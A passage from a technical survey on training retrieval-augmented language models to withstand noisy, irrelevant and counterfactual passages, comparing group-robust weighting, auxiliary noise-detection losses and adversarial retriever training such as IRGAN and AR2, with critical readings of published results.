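V-REx is softer than a hard maximum only when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 10$ it behaves much like RAAT, except that the two middle contexts also affect the update.

Krueger and colleagues argue that a model may have to accept a higher training loss to stop relying on a shortcut. In one of their tests, a model classifies coloured handwritten digits as low or high. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training sets, but the link between colour and label is reversed in the test set. Minimising the average loss gave 17.1% test accuracy, and minimising the worse of the two training losses gave 22.3%. Both methods did poorly because relying on colour lowers both training losses. V-REx reached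 68.7% but lost about 16 points of training accuracy. However, some of these results depend on settings tuned on the test set. On four standard datasets, with settings chosen without the test data, V-REx scored within a point of minimising the average loss.

The variance also reveals only shortcuts that work better in some groups than in others. For instance, V-REx would barely penalise a model for always believing the first passage if the golden passage came first in every context. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) object in *Risk Variance Penalization* that V-REx lacks a theoretical justification, and propose a slightly different penalty with a scheme for setting its strength.

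### Losses that training can't lower

Like the hard maximum, these rules can emphasize losses that better reading can't lower, because the reference answer is wrong or the context doesn't contain the answer. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx doesn't distinguish this kind of noise from underfitting and may push a model towards equally bad predictions everywhere. V-REx did poorly on their synthetic tasks in which some data was inherently noisier.

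Adding the answer-free context about blue whales, which has a loss of 4.0, affects each rule differently. A single group DRO update from equal weights at $\eta = 1$ gives the whale group 88% of the weight and leaves the counterfactual group with 5%. The mean loss rises to 1.25, just above the counterfactual loss of 1.20, so the V-REx penalty now slightly reduces the weight on the Boba Fett passage. CVaR over the worst two of the five groups works best here because it keeps half the weight on that passage, but choosing the fraction well requires some idea of how many groups are hopeless.

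Mislabelled questions do less harm when they are spread evenly over the groups, because they raise every group's average loss by a similar amount. They do more harm when the rule selects individual questions. If 2% of questions have wrong reference answers and these have the highest losses, they make up 40% of the worst 5%.

A common remedy is to compare each loss with that of a reference model, so that the weights reflect how much the model can still improve. Oren and colleagues subtracted the reference loss and called the result the excess loss. Ma and colleagues divided by the reference loss instead. They needed a correction because they were training search models on 25 datasets with very different losses. After 1,000 steps, the loss was 3.93 on questions from Yahoo Answers but 0.69 on DuReader, a Chinese search dataset, so plain group DRO would have put most of its weight on Yahoo Answers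 whether or not the model could still improve there.

They used each version to set the sampling proportions for a small search model, then tested the model on search in English (BeIR), in 18 languages (MIRACL) and across languages (MKQA). Higher scores are better.

| How the weights were set | BeIR | MIRACL | MKQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all datasets | 47.5 | 45.8 | 61.3 |
| From the raw loss | 47.2 | 47.0 | 61.5 |
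| From the loss minus the reference loss | 47.5 | 45.3 | 60.1 |
| From the loss divided by the reference loss | 48.3 | 49.1 | 62.2 |

Subtracting the reference loss did no better than equal weights on any of the three datasets, although the paper marks its MKQA score as a gain. Subtraction probably didn't help because it leaves the datasets' losses on different scales. A loss 10% above the reference is an excess of 0.39 on Yahoo Answers but only 0.07 on DuReader.

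In RAG the groups share the same questions and answers, so scale should matter less, and either correction could handle the whale context. Suppose the reference model has a loss of 3.9 on the whale context and 0.80 on the Boba Fett context. The excess is then 0.1 for the whales and 0.4 for Boba Fett, and the ratios are 1.03 and 1.5. Both measures shift the weight back to the Boba Fett context, where the model can learn to read better. This works only if the reference model resists false passages better than the model in training. If both models have a loss of 1.20 on the Boba Fett context, the excess is zero, and the weight shifts away from the weakness that training should correct.

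### Models that fit every group

Weighting matters only while some groups still have a substantial loss. A large model can often memorise its training data, after which every $L_k$ is close to zero, the exponential update barely moves the weights, and there is little gradient left to distribute. Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this on three classification tasks, each with a misleading pattern that fails for a small group:

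- Waterbirds, where most water birds appear against water. Only 56 of 4,795 training photos show one on land.
- CelebA, where hair colour correlates with gender and blond men are rare.
- MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction.

Here is the test accuracy on the worst group:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
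|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, to convergence | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, to convergence | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Average loss, stopped early | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

At convergence, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. Group DRO then made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI, though it still gained 17 points on Waterbirds. Stopping early kept the models from fitting every example, so the choice of weights mattered again, and the robust models lost at most 3 points of average accuracy. A strong penalty on large parameters worked about as well for the two image tasks but did not help BERT, the language model used for MultiNLI. Early stopping is therefore the better-supported remedy for answer models. RAAT makes only two passes over 4,500 questions, so it may never have reached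 the point where weighting stops mattering.

Models also overfit small groups more easily, so low training loss on a small group is weaker evidence that the model will do well on new examples from it. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this with a group adjustment, which adds $C/\sqrt{n_k}$ to the loss of a group with $n_k$ examples before comparing the groups. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell by about 3 points. It would not change the comparison in a set-up like RAAT's, because every question appears in every group and the added term is the same for all. It could help where the groups come from real search results and some kinds of noise are rare.

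The same paper compares adaptive weights with a fixed mixture, which partly substitutes for the control run missing from RAAT. Sampling every group equally often gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds, 83.3% on CelebA and 64.8% on MultiNLI, while group DRO, which adapts the weights, reached 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7%. These are classification tasks, and equal shares may not be the best fixed mixture, but the gap on MultiNLI is large. Sagawa and colleagues also construct a non-convex example in which no fixed weights lead to the robust solution.

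### Use in retrieval and question answering

More of this work has been on search models than on answer models. According to Ma and colleagues, a 2022 method called COCO-DR applied a variant of group DRO to a small search model, with clusters of similar queries from one dataset as the groups. Ma and colleagues instead use a model with half a billion parameters to learn a weight for each of 25 datasets, then train larger models on data drawn in those fixed proportions. Across six models of up to 8 billion parameters, scores rose by an average of 2.4 points on MIRACL but only 0.4 on BeIR, where the larger models gained almost nothing. The learned weights favoured multilingual data, which explains much of the difference.

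The same procedure could be applied to noise types in RAG. A small answer model would learn the proportion of each type, and a large one would then train on that mixture with the ordinary loss. This would address the problem, raised by Fang and colleagues, that finding a good fixed mixture takes many trial runs, provided that the same noise is hard for both small and large models.

Ding and colleagues applied V-REx to answer models, with retrieval conditions such as golden passages, top search results and noisy ones as the groups. Their tables label the method "IRM", after invariant risk minimisation, but their formula is V-REx's. IRM is a different method that looks for features on which one classifier is optimal in every group. They don't report $\beta$, so it is unclear whether their version mildly reweighted the groups or raised the loss on easy contexts. It averaged higher than RAAT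 on both Llama models they tested, but on the newer model, simple training on the top search result beat both methods.

Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FinRegQA-EU*, tested group weighting on questions about European financial regulation. They created pairs of answers by corrupting some, for instance by swapping in the wrong law, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model to prefer the better answer in each pair. Group robust preference optimisation, which gives more weight to groups of pairs with a high loss, scored 2.06 out of 5 with a panel of language-model judges, against 2.09 for the unweighted method. The two tied on citation accuracy. With 359 training pairs and 100 test questions, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, and it did not test resistance to bad passages. The method's abbreviation, GRPO, more often stands for group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated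 reinforcement learning algorithm.

The abbreviation "DRO" is also ambiguous, because *Direct Retrieval-augmented Optimization* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses it for joint training of an answer model and a second model that selects its passages. The selector learns to choose passages that make the correct answer more probable, so the training is cooperative, with no adversary or worst case.

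## Teaching the model to recognise noisy passages

The answer loss rewards a model for writing "Lando Calrissian" whether or not it detected that the Boba Fett passage was false. Several methods therefore add a second, auxiliary loss, such as RAAT's classification loss, that trains the model to assess its context as well as answer from it.

### RAAT's noise-classification loss

For every token it reads, a language model computes a vector called a hidden state, which in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers. Fang and colleagues attach a linear layer that turns a hidden state into four probabilities, one for each version of the question. The loss for version $x_k$ is the cross-entropy, which is the negative log of the probability given to the correct label:

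$$\ell_k = -\log p(k \mid x_k), \qquad k\in\{g,i,r,c\}$$

The labels need no manual annotation, because Fang and colleagues built the contexts and know what they put in each. All four versions contribute to the loss for recognising noise, whereas the answer loss mainly uses the hardest one.

The classification loss has a weight of 1, against 2 for the adversarial loss, but its influence also depends on its size. A model that guesses among four labels has a loss of $\ln 4$, about 1.39, on each version. The paper doesn't specify whether the method averages or adds the four losses. If it averages them, the classification loss starts at 1.39, below the doubled adversarial loss of 2.60 in the Falcon example. If it adds them, the classification loss starts at 5.55, above the adversarial loss.

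Fang and colleagues retrained the model without this loss and compared the two on the 3,000 test questions:

| Test condition | F1 with classification | F1 without | EM with classification | EM without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden only | 87.15 | 86.76 | 83.07 | 82.77 |
| Golden + irrelevant | 86.80 | 86.45 | 82.73 | 82.27 |
| Golden + relevant | 85.14 | 84.69 | 81.00 | 80.63 |
| Golden + counterfactual | 86.29 | 85.54 | 82.10 | 81.20 |
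| Average | 86.35 | 85.86 | 82.23 | 81.71 |

The average gain in exact match is about 16 questions in 3,000, ranging from 9 with the golden passage alone to 27 under counterfactual noise. The gains in the four conditions are not independent evidence, because the same two models answered the same questions in each. Only one run of each model is reported, so a difference of half a point could easily be chance.

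### Evidence of "noise awareness"

Fang and colleagues also looked for signs that the model distinguishes the types of noise internally. They plotted the last token's hidden state for many contexts using t-SNE, which draws long vectors as points on a plane, keeping close neighbours together where possible. Models trained with RetRobust or on golden passages alone produced poorly separated clusters. After RAAT, the counterfactual contexts formed a group far from the rest, while the golden, irrelevant and relevant ones stayed close together.

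The plot shows two groups, although the training used four labels. A classifier that recognised every counterfactual context and guessed among the other three labels would be right half the time. RAAT's classifier may do much better, since a linear layer can use directions that a two-dimensional plot doesn't show, but the paper doesn't report its accuracy.

The plots also don't show whether the classification loss caused the separation, because they don't include the version of RAAT trained without it. Neither of the other two models had trained on counterfactual passages, so training on such passages with RAAT's answer loss alone might have produced the same cluster. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports a similar separation in a preliminary study of models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Replacing key names in a passage with others of the same type was enough to move those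 models' hidden states into a clearly different region.

The blue whale passage barely moves the hidden state, but a random passage can move it a long way when it is the only passage in the context. Yeh and Li (2026) showed this in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, using three models from the Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen3 families. Single random passages shifted the last prompt token's state far from its position without retrieval, often further than on-topic passages did. When the context held several passages, one good passage kept the state in place and suppressed the effect of the noise. RAAT's contexts always include a golden passage, which would explain why three of its four types have similar hidden states.

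Yeh and Li also found that the models declined to answer more often when these shifts were larger. The table gives results for Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA questions that it could answer without retrieval. The "base" model was not trained to follow instructions.

| Single passage in the context | Base: correct | Base: declined | Instruction-tuned: correct | Instruction-tuned: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
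| Contains or supports the answer | 92.4% | 3.4% | 90.4% | 3.1% |
| On topic, no support | 79.5% | 4.7% | 8.5% | 61.8% |
| Random | 89.4% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 97.6% |

The instruction-tuned model evidently distinguishes a random passage from a useful one, but it then refuses questions whose answers it knows. Recognising noise is therefore not enough. The model also has to learn how to answer once it has recognised noise, and RAAT's classification loss has no term for that. The linear layer's output never feeds into the answer, so the loss can help only by changing parameters that classification and answering share. Fang and colleagues did not test whether the answers depend on the classification, for example by removing the relevant directions from the hidden state and checking whether accuracy falls.

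### Scoring the passage before answering

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *REAR*, make the answer depend on the judgement by design. Their model handles one passage at a time:

1. It reads the question and the passage, and a linear layer turns the last hidden state into a relevance score.
2. Another layer turns the score back into a vector and adds it to the model's input.
3. The model writes an answer. Training teaches it to rely on the passage when the score is high and on memory when the score is low.
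4. After doing this for every passage, the system chooses among the answers.

The simpler method chooses the answer whose passage has the highest relevance score. The default method also sets that score to zero, as if the passage were irrelevant, and measures the probability the model still assigns to the same answer. It combines the result with the original relevance score.

Each training target is the average of a passage's yes-or-no label and its score from a reranker, a small model that rates how well a passage matches a question. Suppose the reranker gives the golden Falcon passage 0.95, the Chewbacca passage 0.70 and the whale passage 0.01. If only the golden passage has a positive label, the targets are about 0.98, 0.35 and 0.01. These targets preserve the difference between a near miss and an unrelated text, which a yes-or-no label alone would lose.

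Two losses train the scoring layer, one to judge whether each passage is relevant and the other to rank each pair of passages by relevance. The published formula for the ranking loss takes the logarithm of $\sigma_i-\sigma_j$, the difference between the two predicted relevance probabilities. This is undefined whenever the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, so the code presumably uses a different formula. A third loss trains the model's answers on both useful and unhelpful passages.

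On Natural Questions, replacing the scoring layer with a written judgement lowered exact match from 53.13 to 38.14. This drop is weaker evidence for the layer than its size suggests, because most of it probably comes from choosing bad passages. Without the layer, the final answer came from a relevant passage only 13.8% of the time, compared with 66.8% for the full model. The paper's other results imply that the top search result is relevant about half the time, so always using that result would have been a stronger baseline than the written judgement.

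The ranking loss matters much less. Dropping it and keeping the yes-or-no loss lowered exact match by 1.25 points, to 51.88. However, the full model scores 53.13 in this ablation and 51.41 in the paper's main results on the same dataset, an unexplained gap of 1.72 points that is larger than the effect of dropping the ranking loss.

Tests with only the top search result give better evidence that the model uses its judgement. When that passage was relevant, REAR scored 73.8 and Self-RAG, an earlier method, scored 73.5. When it was irrelevant, they scored 20.1 and 6.2. REAR therefore seems better at answering from memory when the passage is irrelevant, though the two models also had different training data.

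However, relevance is a poor guide to truth. A passage in which Han Solo wins the ship from Boba Fett matches the question as well as the golden passage, and a reranker would score it highly. When Zhu and colleagues tested REAR on Natural Questions with five search results and five fabricated passages per question, its exact match was 31.6. They attribute the drop from its published scores mainly to ranking passages before answering. Their set-up also differed from the published one in other ways, but the explanation is plausible.

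### Judgements written as text

The other designs make the judgement part of the text that the model learns to write, so they can train it with the ordinary next-token loss and need no new layer.

*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adds special tokens to the vocabulary for four judgements: whether to search, whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence just written, and how useful the response is on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4 supplied between 4,000 and 20,000 labels for each kind of judgement. A critic model, Llama 2 7B, learned from these labels and then inserted the tokens into 150,000 training examples. The answer model trained on these examples, but the loss excluded the retrieved text so that the model would learn to judge passages without learning to write them.

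When Self-RAG answers a question, it processes several passages in parallel and writes a candidate sentence for each. A candidate's score rises with the probabilities of the favourable tokens. Users can change the weights in this score without retraining the model. For instance, a higher weight on support gives more accurate citations but less fluent text.

Asai and colleagues report that performance dropped sharply when they trained the model without the tokens and always gave it the top passage, using 50,000 examples for both versions. In a broader comparison, a 7B model fine-tuned on the same question-answer pairs, but without tokens or passages in training, reached 48.7% accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, while Self-RAG reached 54.9%. On another dataset, citation precision was 5.0 for the fine-tuned model and 66.9 for Self-RAG. This comparison can't separate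 the effect of the tokens from that of training with passages, but such a large citation gap is hard to explain without the tokens.

The quality of the judgements is less clear. The critic agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time on most kinds of judgement. But Wang and colleagues found that Self-RAG's relevance judgements on Natural Questions were right only 19.8% of the time, compared with 74.0% for REAR. A score that low suggests that Self-RAG calls nearly every passage relevant, or that the two papers define relevance differently. Neither the relevance token nor the support token would flag the Boba Fett passage, because it is on topic and fully supports the answer "Boba Fett".

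Zhu and colleagues use a simpler task to prepare ATM's answer model for its adversarial rounds, in which the model must write out the golden document given the question and the retrieved passages. Most of the target is easy copying, so nearly all of the useful training signal comes from the first few words, which determine which document the model copies. The main ablations don't isolate this task, so its contribution is unknown. In a related approach, *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* trains a separate model to run before the answer model and summarise only the passages containing the answer.

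### Detecting defects in a list of passages

*RbFT* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides the most informative ablation because it trains models on two tasks both separately and together. In *defects detection*, the model reads five passages and labels each as helpful, possibly relevant but unhelpful, irrelevant, or incorrect. In *utility extraction*, it answers the question from a list of passages, some or all of which are defective. Both tasks use the next-token loss, and at test time the model answers without writing any labels.

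The labels come from how the researchers built the lists. They started with the top five search results and randomly replaced some of them:

- Results ranked below 50 served as unhelpful passages.
- Random passages from the corpus served as irrelevant ones.
- For incorrect ones, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model invented a wrong answer and rewrote the original passage around it.

Any original result left in place counts as helpful, even if it doesn't contain the answer. The Chewbacca passage would therefore be "helpful" at rank 2 and "unhelpful" at rank 60.

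The table gives exact-match scores for Llama 3.2 3B, averaged over three question collections. The detection-only model also trained on ordinary question answering with the original passages, because training on verdicts alone would have made its answers worse.

| Passages at test time | No fine-tuning | Detection | Utility extraction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 43.8 | 49.7 | 42.7 | 48.4 |
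| Each replaced with 40% probability, mixed defects | 36.8 | 43.7 | 39.2 | 44.4 |
| All replaced, mixed defects | 11.4 | 25.7 | 29.5 | 31.9 |
| All replaced, incorrect passages | 9.0 | 22.7 | 30.3 | 33.8 |

The detection column is hard to interpret because no model was trained on the ordinary questions alone. Some of the gain over the untuned model may come from learning to give short answers. The last two columns are a fairer comparison because both models were trained on defective lists for the same number of steps. Adding detection raised scores by 2.4 to 5.7 points in these conditions, and by 2.8 to 3.9 points for a Qwen model of similar size.

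For Llama, detection helps most when the list still contains good passages, presumably because the model can then tell them from the bad ones and use them. When every passage is defective, the model can only answer from memory, which utility extraction trains directly.

### One label per context or one per passage

Detection helps more in RbFT than classification does in RAAT, and the labels are probably part of the reason, though the comparison is loose because the models, data and tests all differ. RAAT gives one label to the whole context. A model can correctly predict the counterfactual label by detecting that two passages disagree about who lost the Falcon, without identifying which one is false. The label then doesn't help it choose between Lando and Boba Fett. RbFT's verdicts require the model to identify the bad passage.

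RAAT's labels also allow shortcuts. The golden-only version contains one passage and the other three contain two, so the model can identify the golden-only version by counting passages. It can detect counterfactual noise by looking for a name that doesn't fit the surrounding text, as in the *Titanic* passage whose sums no longer add up. A false document written from scratch would not have this kind of inconsistency. A rewritten passage, as in RbFT, should have fewer, but one small model wrote all of RbFT's rewritten passages, and its style might be recognisable.

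Real search results are also harder to label than constructed ones. *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression* notes that one document can belong to several detailed noise types, and uses only two types. An outdated passage about a company's chief executive, for example, is on topic, lacks the correct answer and supplies a wrong one.

Even so, adding some auxiliary signal is reasonable. A short factual answer gives the model little to learn from beyond its first token, while RbFT's detection task adds five verdicts for every question. A score or verdict can also be useful after training, as in REAR and Self-RAG, where it determines which answer the user sees. RAAT lacks this second advantage because it does not use its classifier when answering.

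The auxiliary classification loss could compete with the answer loss. In RAAT, the gap penalty pushes the model to do equally well on all four versions of a question, while the classification loss pushes the hidden states of those versions apart. The model can do both, since separating four classes takes at most three of the 4,096 available dimensions, and the ablation shows no sign of harm at the chosen weight. Fang and colleagues tested only that weight and zero, so a heavier classification loss might still hurt.

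Detection may not require training the answer model. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, have a separate language model read the context, question and answer, and fit a simple classifier to its middle-layer hidden states to find answers that the context doesn't support. They measure how often an unsupported answer gets a higher suspicion score than a supported one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In all four models they tried, the classifier scored at least 0.166 higher than asking the model outright. This favours reading a judgement from hidden states, as REAR does, over having the model write it. The classifier needed strict limits on its complexity to work on new examples, so RAAT's classifier, whose accuracy is unreported, may also work poorly on them. The method also checks only whether the context supports an answer, so it would accept "Boba Fett" whenever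 the false passage was in the list.

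## Adversarial training between search models: IRGAN and AR2

RAAT's adversary picks from four contexts that Fang and colleagues prepared in advance. An adversary that picks from millions of passages has to search them, so a search model is the natural choice. Before RAG became common, researchers had worked out how to train a search model as an adversary against a second search model. These systems contain no answer model, but they show how to train an adversary that selects existing text, and what goes wrong when that text turns out to be correct.

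### Generative adversarial networks

The idea of two competing models comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into a sample, such as an image, and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a sample is real:

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

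Training alternates between updating the discriminator to raise this value on a batch of real and generated samples and updating the generator to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the discriminator to police and the generator to counterfeiters. In the ideal solution, the generator reproduces the real data exactly and the discriminator outputs ½ for everything, but they can't guarantee that neural networks will reach it. They contrast their design with an older method, in which a model learns to distinguish real data from a fixed noise distribution. Learning in that method slows sharply once the model is roughly right, and fixed-noise training in RAG has the same weakness.

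### IRGAN's selector and discriminator

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *IRGAN*, applied the idea to search. For each query $q$, the training data label a few documents as relevant and leave the rest unlabelled. One model selects documents from this pool. The paper calls it the generator, but it writes nothing, so *selector* is a clearer name. It gives each document a score $g_\theta(q,d)$ and draws documents with probability

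$$p_\theta(d\mid q) = \frac{e^{g_\theta(q,d)/\tau}}{\sum_{d'} e^{g_\theta(q,d')/\tau}}$$

where a low temperature $\tau$ concentrates the draws on the top-scoring documents. The discriminator has its own score $f_\phi(q,d)$, which the logistic function $\sigma$ turns into a probability of relevance, $D(d\mid q)=\sigma(f_\phi(q,d))$. The objective follows the one for images:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \sum_{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{d\sim p_{\text{true}}(d\mid q_n)}[\log D(d\mid q_n)] + \mathbb{E}_{d\sim p_\theta(d\mid q_n)}[\log(1-D(d\mid q_n))]\Big)$$

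The discriminator trains as an ordinary classifier, with labelled documents as positive examples and the selector's picks as negative ones. Each update to the selector makes it more likely to pick documents that the discriminator classifies as relevant. A perfect selector would therefore return only relevant documents, so the selector can serve as the finished search model.

That is the *pointwise* version. In the *pairwise* version, the discriminator judges whether two documents are in the right order. The selector takes the less relevant document from a labelled pair and matches it with an unlabelled one meant to look like the more relevant document. The discriminator is the model used to rank the results in this version.

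### Why selecting a document needs a policy gradient

An image generator can learn from a gradient that passes through its pixels, but a selector makes a discrete choice of document, which has no useful gradient. A small change in the selector's parameters usually leaves the choice unchanged and occasionally switches it to a completely different document.

The *probability* of each choice does change smoothly, and so does the average reward. If $R(d)$ is the reward for selecting document $d$, then

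$$\nabla_\theta \sum_i p_\theta(d_i\mid q)R(d_i) = \mathbb{E}_{d\sim p_\theta}\big[R(d)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(d\mid q)\big] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(d_k)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(d_k\mid q)$$

The first step uses the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, and the second estimates the average from $K$ documents drawn from the selector. This is REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method in reinforcement learning. It needs a reward for each document drawn, but no gradient through the document.

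Suppose the pool for the Falcon question holds three unlabelled passages, and the reward is the discriminator's probability of relevance. The average reward is 0.51. The last column is the exact gradient of the average reward with respect to each passage's score, at a temperature of 1.

| Passage | Selector's probability | Reward | Gradient on its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han wins the ship from Lando | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.078 |
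| Han flies the ship with Chewbacca | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.045 |
| Blue whales eat krill | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.123 |

The exact gradient lowers the whale passage's score, but an estimate from a single draw may not. The passage's reward of 0.1 is positive, so an update that draws it raises its score. Over many draws, the larger rewards of the other passages outweigh this effect, but individual updates are very noisy. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward reduces the noise. With $b = 0.51$, the reward for the same draw becomes −0.41, and the update lowers the whale passage's score. The baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged because the probabilities always sum to 1, so $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log p_\theta]=0$.

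The ideal baseline is roughly the average reward for the query, but calculating it over a large pool takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues instead used a cruder constant baseline of 0.5 for every query, by replacing the usual GAN reward, $\log\sigma(f_\phi)$, with $2\sigma(f_\phi)-1$. They dropped the logarithm because it takes huge negative values early in training, when the discriminator gives the selector's picks very low scores, and this can make the parameters explode.

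### IRGAN's results

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In web search, the models ranked documents for 784 queries, each with about 5 relevant documents and 1,000 unlabelled ones. In recommendation, they predicted which films a user would give five stars. In question answering, they searched 500 candidate replies for the one correct answer to a customer's insurance question. Precision at 5 (P@5) is the share of the top five results that are relevant, and P@1 is the share of questions with a correct top result.

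| Task | Measure | Best baseline | IRGAN pointwise | IRGAN pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | P@5 | 0.1352 | 0.1657 | 0.1676 |
| Recommendation, Movielens | P@5 | 0.3474 | 0.3750 | – |
| Recommendation, Netflix | P@5 | 0.3790 | 0.4335 | – |
| Question answering, test 1 | P@1 | 0.6294 | – | 0.6444 |
| Question answering, test 2 | P@1 | 0.6006 | – | 0.6111 |

The 24% gain in web search seems to come from a tiny test set. All the web search scores in this table are multiples of 1/525, which suggests 105 queries with five results each. If so, pairwise IRGAN found 88 relevant documents and the baseline found 71. The question answering gains amount to 27 and 19 more correct answers out of 1,800.

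The temperature also affected performance, which in web search was best at 0.2 and fell at lower and higher values. Always picking the top-scoring documents therefore did worse than picking them most of the time.

### Whether the selector helps

These gains could come from the selector improving through competition, as a GAN's generator does, or just from the discriminator training on harder negative examples, which simpler methods could also supply. The paper's learning curves are mixed. In the pointwise version, the selector improves and becomes the better model. In pairwise question answering, the discriminator improves while the selector gets worse during training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the selector rarely gets a positive reward there because each question has only one correct answer.

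Deshpande and Khapra (2020), in *Evaluating a Generative Adversarial Framework for Information Retrieval*, tested the second explanation by removing the selector. Their Single-D model has one discriminator, which draws its own negatives with probability proportional to its current scores. Dual-D has two discriminators that supply negatives to each other. The recommendation column uses Movielens, and the baselines are the strongest in the paper's comparison.

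| Model | Web search, P@5 | Recommendation, P@5 | Question answering, P@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 0.1352 | 0.3474 | 0.629 |
| IRGAN (better version) | 0.1676 | 0.3750 | 0.616 |
| Single-D | 0.1676 | 0.3675 | 0.614 |
| Dual-D | 0.1733 | 0.3450 | 0.623 |

They conclude that their models beat IRGAN on two of the three tasks, but this overstates small differences. If the web search test really had 105 queries, Dual-D's lead there is three documents. In recommendation, Dual-D falls below a baseline that IRGAN beats. Single-D's result is more informative because it has no opponent, yet it equals IRGAN in web search and comes close elsewhere. They describe Single-D's deficit in recommendation as 7 more mistakes over 943 users, but with five recommendations per user it is about 35.

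IRGAN's question answering result is weaker than the comparison with Single-D suggests. Deshpande and Khapra could not reproduce the published score of 0.644, even with the original random seeds. Their run reached 0.616, below the 0.629 of a baseline that picks hard negatives using its own scores.

They blame the constant baseline for the selector's decline. Suppose the discriminator gives nearly every document for a query a probability of about 0.05. With a baseline of 0.05, the selector's ordinary wrong picks would barely affect the update. With a baseline of 0.5, each wrong pick is penalised by 0.45, and which documents get penalised depends mostly on chance. This should do most harm where relevant documents are rare. Relevant documents make up 0.2% of candidates in question answering, 0.5% in web search and 1.5% in recommendation, the one task where IRGAN beat both alternatives. The pattern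 fits their explanation, but their proof gives only a lower bound on the variance, and they did not retrain IRGAN with a baseline for each query. The declining curves they cite also come from the pairwise version, where the evidence favours the simpler explanation that the discriminator gains from hard negatives. In the pointwise version the selector does improve, but a model that picks its own negatives does nearly as well.

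### Correct passages that count as wrong

IRGAN's objective has another problem, which a better baseline would not fix. As the selector improves, more of its picks are relevant documents that nobody labelled, and the discriminator trains to reject them. Wang and colleagues argue that these documents resemble the labelled ones, so training on the labelled ones raises the unlabelled documents' scores again. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how often it happens.

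The same problem affects dense retrievers, which train on a question, a passage known to answer it and several negatives. Training moves the question's vector towards the answering passage and away from the negatives. The retriever learns little from random negatives because they are too easy. The usual remedy is *hard negatives*, passages that rank highly for the question but are not labelled relevant. *Boosted Dense Retriever* (2021) describes how retrievers can mine their own: a trained retriever fetches new hard negatives, another is trained on those, and the process repeats until the scores stop rising. ANCE, a well-known method of this kind, refreshes its negatives every 10,000 training steps, according to *Optimizing Dense Retrieval Model Training with Hard Negatives* (2021). Like Single-D, this kind of mining adapts to the model's current mistakes without an opponent.

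A *false negative* is a hard negative that does answer the question. In MS MARCO, a large collection of Bing queries, annotators marked an average of 1.1 relevant passages per question, out of 8.8 million. In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) manually checked the top-ranked unlabeled passages for 100 of these questions and found that about 70% were relevant or highly relevant. For a question asking how many kilohertz are in a megahertz, the second-ranked "negative" included the fact that 0.005 megahertz equals 5 kilohertz.

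They also measured how much unfiltered hard negatives hurt the retriever, using mean reciprocal rank (MRR@10). This metric averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or 0 if none is in the top ten, and papers usually multiply it by 100. Their retriever scored 33.3 with random negatives and only 26.0 with unfiltered hard ones. They then scored the candidates with a *cross-encoder*, a slower model that reads the question and passage together, and kept only those that scored below 0.1. With these negatives, the retriever reached 36.4.

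Unfiltered negatives are not always this harmful. *Condenser* (2021) reports that a retriever with better pre-training improved when trained on hard negatives it had mined itself, without filtering. The paper attributes this to better retrievers finding better negatives. It also reports that cross-encoder filtering takes thousands of times as much compute as mining.

### AR2: a retriever against a ranker

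AR2, introduced in *Adversarial Retriever-Ranker for Dense Text Retrieval* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021), trains a dense retriever against a cross-encoder ranker. The retriever is a *dual-encoder*, which encodes questions and passages separately, so the system can compute all the passage vectors in advance and search millions of them quickly. The ranker has three times as many parameters and is more accurate, but it is too slow to run on a whole corpus.

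The retriever proposes a set of $n$ negatives, $\mathbb{D}_q^-$, and the ranker has to pick out the labelled passage $d$ from among them:

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{D}_q^-\sim G_\theta(q,\cdot)}\left[\log\frac{e^{D_\phi(q,d)}}{\sum_{d'\in\{d\}\cup\mathbb{D}_q^-}e^{D_\phi(q,d')}}\right]$$

$G_\theta$ is the retriever's score and $D_\phi$ is the ranker's. The objective is *contrastive*, meaning it compares passages for the same question, whereas IRGAN's pointwise discriminator scores each document separately.

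Choosing passages is still a discrete step, so the retriever again needs a policy gradient. The probability of drawing a whole set has no simple formula, so Zhang and colleagues compare one negative at a time with the labelled passage. Removing the other negatives can only make the ranker's task easier, which makes this an upper bound on the value that the retriever is trying to lower. The reward for proposing $d^-$ becomes

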